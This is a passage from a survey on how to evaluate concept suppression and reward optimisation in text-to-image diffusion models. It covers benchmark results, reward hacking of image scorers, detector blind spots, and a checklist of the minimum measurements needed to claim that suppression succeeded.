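To measure suppression, researchers generate images from prompts that tend to produce the unwanted content and count how many a detector flags. They need to compare this count with one from the original model. Patel and colleagues, for example, trained a few-step model to stop generating ordinary objects. Before training, a classifier recognised French horns in all of the model's attempts to draw them, but cassette players in only 7.6 per cent. Both rates fell to zero after training, but the drop for cassette players is little evidence of suppression because the model rarely drew them recognisably to begin with.

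For harmless prompts, the original and trained models generate images from the same captions and random seeds. LPIPS measures how much the images differ, but images can change without getting worse. In the nudity tests on DreamShaper, SAFREE, a method that needs no retraining, changed harmless images a great deal (an LPIPS of 0.337), yet their CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions, only fell from 0.306 to 0.305. LPIPS should therefore be used together with a measure of caption match.

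The subjects most at risk of being lost are those that resemble the forbidden content, and ordinary captions rarely mention them. For nudity, these might be babies, swimmers and marble statues. The developer needs to list these subjects and measure the success rate for each.

To test variety, the developer can generate several images for each prompt and average the perceptual distance between them, as Bao and colleagues did for DiffusionNFT. This test could catch a model that generates the same woman in the same grey coat for every risky prompt, even if the model passed the other three tests.

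### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven ways of removing a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5. None of the seven uses preference training, but the results show how much the answers to the first three questions can differ. The benchmark uses about 10,000 prompts per concept, written by a language model. To cover related subjects, it takes the 100 dictionary words closest to the concept according to CLIP and generates ten images for each.

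The table gives their results for nudity. FID and ImageReward come from 30,000 ordinary captions.

| Method | Flagged images on nudity prompts | FID | ImageReward | Related subjects drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.5% | 13.2 | 0.172 | 60.9% |
| UCE | 51.4% | 14.0 | 0.190 | 57.1% |
| MACE | 39.9% | 22.2 | −1.403 | 13.3% |
| Selective Amnesia | 29.8% | 53.4 | −0.781 | 9.7% |
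| SLD | 22.5% | 17.8 | 0.107 | 54.1% |
| ESD | 22.2% | 15.7 | −0.284 | 12.4% |
| Receler | 16.3% | 15.9 | −0.066 | 32.7% |

Each method had to remove nudity, violence and disturbing content from the same model at once, so the last three columns reflect the damage from all three removals. The paper gives two FIDs for MACE, 22.2 in the main results and 13.3 in the appendix. The lower figure would mean that ordinary pictures were as good as before, but it is probably a copying error, because it is exactly MACE's average over all the models in the benchmark.

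Selective Amnesia comes closest to avoiding nudity by drawing people badly. It cut the share of flagged images from 51.5 to 29.8 per cent, but FID quadrupled, and the model went from drawing a baby in all ten attempts to drawing one in none.

ESD's FID is only 2.5 points above the original model's, but ESD also generated no babies or dolls, a failure that is easier to overlook. SLD suppressed nudity about as well as ESD and kept most of the related subjects. However, it works by steering the sampler with a fixed list of unwanted terms, so anyone who has the weights can switch it off. UCE preserved nearly all subjects but largely failed to suppress nudity.

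MACE has a far better FID than Selective Amnesia but a much worse ImageReward. FID ignores the captions, so a model can get an acceptable score by producing plausible images that don't match them.

Removing a harmless target can also damage related subjects while leaving general quality intact. When Receler removed the cartoon character Pikachu, FID barely changed, from 13.20 to 13.27. But the model then drew a banana in only one of ten attempts, down from eight, and a yellow bird in one of ten, down from ten. The removal had also erased much of what CLIP places near a small yellow creature. Ten images per word is a small sample, but a drop from ten to one is too large to be chance.

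Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, attribute such losses partly to defining the target with one keyword. The model's representations of "man" and "woman", for instance, overlap, so erasing "man" also weakens "woman". During training, they pair the keyword with many contexts, such as "waving" and "in a red suit", and report better removal and less damage to neighbouring concepts.

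### Preference-trained models in similar tests

The closest equivalent for preference training is the few-step comparison by Patel and colleagues, which also covers versions of ESD and other concept-removal methods.

DUO's results show why related subjects need their own test. When used to remove Angelina Jolie from DreamShaper-V8-LCM, DUO reduced recognition of other celebrities far more than CePU did. On harmless pictures unrelated to celebrities, however, the two methods had similarly low LPIPS (0.035 for DUO and 0.029 for CePU), so those scores alone would make them look equally selective.

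For nudity, preference training compares well with the older approach. On SD-Turbo, one version of ESD cut NudeNet detections by 96.2 per cent, but the CLIP score of harmless pictures fell from 0.313 to 0.259. Diffusion-DPO cut detections by 93.2 per cent and left the CLIP score at 0.310. The ranking may differ on ordinary diffusion models, because SD-Turbo is a few-step model and neither loss was designed for that kind.

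A comparison at a single setting can also favour whichever method its developers tuned more gently. Patel and colleagues therefore varied the constant that controls how far each preference-trained model may drift, and plotted suppression against the change in harmless pictures. For nudity, the constant ranged from 100 to 2,000. Methods are easiest to compare at points where they suppress equally.

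None of the measures in this comparison covers variety. The evidence on variety comes from models that developers trained for general quality.

### Lost variety

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the term preference mode collapse for preference-tuned diffusion models producing images with the same faces, styles, layouts and tones even when the prompts differ. The existing methods they compare either score well on human preference but produce little variety, or keep their variety but score worse. They present their own method, D²-Align, as a way to get both high preference scores and variety.

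A reward model scores one image at a time, so its score doesn't reflect whether the last thousand violinists had the same face. If one kind of face scores slightly higher than the rest, training favors producing it every time. This fits the loss of variety that Bao and colleagues measured after training on PickScore.

Perceptual distance can miss some loss of variety because backgrounds and layout take up most of a picture. Images of the same woman in ten different rooms might still score as varied. Based on Chen and colleagues' list, it may be worth checking faces, style, layout and tone separately. FID also reacts to lost variety, but it combines that loss with every other change, so a rise in FID doesn't identify the cause.

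Suppression could reduce variety in the same way. DUO's safe pictures for nudity, for example, all came from the prompt "dressed", so a model trained on them could respond to many different risky prompts with a narrow range of clothed figures. Whether this happens is an open question.

### When the labeller and the judge are alike

A scorer's mark for an image can be written as $q + b$, where $q$ is what people value in the image and $b$ is the scorer's error, such as a bias toward bright colours. Training on that scorer's labels raises both. Suppose it raises $q$ by 0.2 and $b$ by 0.8. People then see a gain of only 0.2, while the scorer that labelled the data shows a gain of 1.0. A second scorer that shares half the error shows a gain of 0.6, which can be mistaken for independent confirmation.

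Scorers in this field are likely to share errors because many build on CLIP or were trained on Pick-a-Pic. Safety work has the same problem when one detector or cost model both labels the training data and scores the results, as in DUO and T2I-SPO.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) measured a weakness the scorers share in detecting structural faults, such as duplicated limbs or warped objects. They collected 202 pairs of images in which people had judged one image free of such faults and the other faulty, then checked which image each scorer rated higher, counting a tie as half a correct choice.

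| Scorer | Sound image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

HPS did no better than chance, and the aesthetic score was higher for the faulty picture significantly more often than not. A developer who trains on one of these scores and checks with the other could therefore record an improvement even though the model still draws violinists with a sixth finger.

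They also trained Janus-Pro on HPS and tracked the other measures. The aesthetic score rose along with HPS, object correctness fell, and PickScore showed no consistent rise. Janus-Pro generates an image piece by piece instead of by diffusion, so its training behaviour may not carry over to diffusion models. The pair test is more general because it evaluates the scorers rather than a particular image generator.

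To address this, they built another scorer for structural faults by refining the instructions to a vision-language model on about 200 example images. Its accuracy on the pairs was 0.80. Adding it to HPS training raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 on the WISE benchmark but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55.

### Rising scores and worse pictures

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in reward scores while people judge the images to be worse. Several recent experiments with diffusion models fit this definition, at least judging by the researchers' own inspection of the images. When *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the images began to collapse into oversaturated colour at around step 160, while the score was still rising. With UnifiedReward as the target, the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style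 instead.

*GDRO* (2026) examined models that FlowGRPO had trained to write legible text. Some images earned full marks from the text reader because lettering dominated the picture, leaving less detail and less of the rest of the prompt. The paper proposes a corrected score that falls when the UnifiedReward score falls. This correction should catch gross failures but may miss finer ones, because UnifiedReward gave equal marks to nearly half of Hong and colleagues' pairs.

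A held-out scorer can still give a useful warning. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training reward and a held-out PickScore rose together at first. Later, PickScore stalled or fell, and the model began adding unrequested people and drifting towards an anime style. A fall in the held-out score is strong evidence that something has gone wrong, because an error shared with the training reward would have pushed it up. A rise is weaker evidence of improvement, since such an error could have caused it.

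More preference data does not remove the problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million human votes and used DiffusionNFT to optimise FLUX.2-dev against it. The reward kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then declined. The same happened with PickScore.

They then added two checklists that a vision-language model answers for every image. The first covers whether the image contains what the prompt requested, with 182,000 questions for 10,000 prompts. The second covers unwanted additions and applies only when the prompt calls for a literal reading. Separate detectors flag known exploits, such as unrequested garbled text or more photorealism than the original model produced for the same prompt.

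When a detector finds an exploit, it cancels any above-average preference reward for that image. With $z$ as the preference reward after normalisation and $v = 1$ when a detector fires, the reward becomes

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

An image with $z = 1.5$ drops to zero, while one with $z = -0.5$ stays at $-0.5$. The rule adds no reward for avoiding the exploit, so the model can't raise its reward simply by satisfying the detectors. The rule works only for exploits that someone has already noticed. The reward model and the checklist judge also start from the same vision-language model and may share some of its errors.

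The final test used blind votes instead of these scorers, collected on Arena, a public site where users compare images from different models. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 points (±14) to 1,202 (±13) after training. On the usual Elo scale, that means voters would prefer the trained model to the original about 60 per cent of the time. Ideogram-4, a stronger model, gained only 20 points, which implies a preference rate of about 53 per cent.

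This is some of the best evidence that training on rewards can improve a strong current model for real users. But Ban and colleagues work at Arena, and their reward model learned from earlier Arena votes. New votes reveal where the reward model misjudges Arena users' preferences, but not whether people with different tastes would agree.

### What detector rates miss

Most safety results depend on a detector, and its mistakes matter most when training has favoured images that it misses. Suppose 50 of 100 images contain nudity and the detector recognises 40 of those. If training removes only the nudity that the detector recognises, the reported rate falls from 40 per cent to zero, but ten images still contain nudity.

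A detector may also measure something broader than its label suggests. Moon and colleagues detected unsafe content with Q16, which flags inappropriate images in general. A picture of a wound generated from a nudity prompt could therefore count as a failure to suppress nudity.

For cartoon characters, a vision-language model judged whether the character was present, and it was right for 83.2 per cent of a set of test images. After removal, it detected some characters in under 1 per cent of images, so false positives must be rare. Most of its mistakes are therefore probably missed characters, which make removal look more complete than it is.

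The choice of prompts can change the result as much as the choice of method. Moon and colleagues note that only 2.8 per cent of I2P's images had a NudeNet probability above one half. They ran the unsafe-content models on I2P and on their own prompts. SLD cut the flagged share by about half on both sets, while MACE cut it by 19 per cent on I2P and 47 per cent on the new prompts. SLD therefore looks far better than MACE only on I2P.

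Results for preference-trained models also vary with the prompt set. On DreamShaper, Diffusion-DPO reduced NudeNet's detections by 98.8 per cent on I2P, but by 86.8 per cent on a set of adversarial prompts. The 91.7 per cent reduction reported for all six sets depends heavily on which sets contribute the most detections.

Suppression can also fail when a prompt is translated or reworded. MACE reduced flagged images on English nudity prompts from 51.5 to 39.9 per cent, but on translations into five European languages the rate was 31.0 per cent, compared with 30.1 for the original model. Pham and colleagues point out that people can avoid using a name, for example by asking for "the first Black U.S. president". A test that uses only the training keyword would record a success in both cases.

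Finally, any such rate describes the model only as it stands, and further fine-tuning can bring suppressed content back.

### The minimum for a claim of success

A claim that training has suppressed some kind of content needs at least these measurements, for both the original and the trained model:

1. **Unwanted content.** Report the share of images that contain it, separately for plain, rephrased, translated and adversarial prompts that played no part in training. The detector should not be the one that screened the training pairs, and people should inspect a random sample of the images it passes. If they find nothing in 300 images, the true share among passed images is probably below 1 per cent.
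2. **Harmless prompts.** Use the same captions and seeds for both models, and report how well the pictures match the captions as well as how much they changed. Add a blind vote by people who did not label the training data.
3. **Related subjects.** Choose the list before training and give a success rate for each subject, because an average can hide the complete loss of one.
4. **Variety.** Generate several images per prompt, for harmless prompts and for those that used to produce the unwanted content, and compare faces and styles as well as overall perceptual distance.

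All four sets of results have to come from the same trained weights and sampler settings. If a developer reports suppression from a strongly trained version and picture quality from a more lightly trained one, the results don't show that any single model achieves both.
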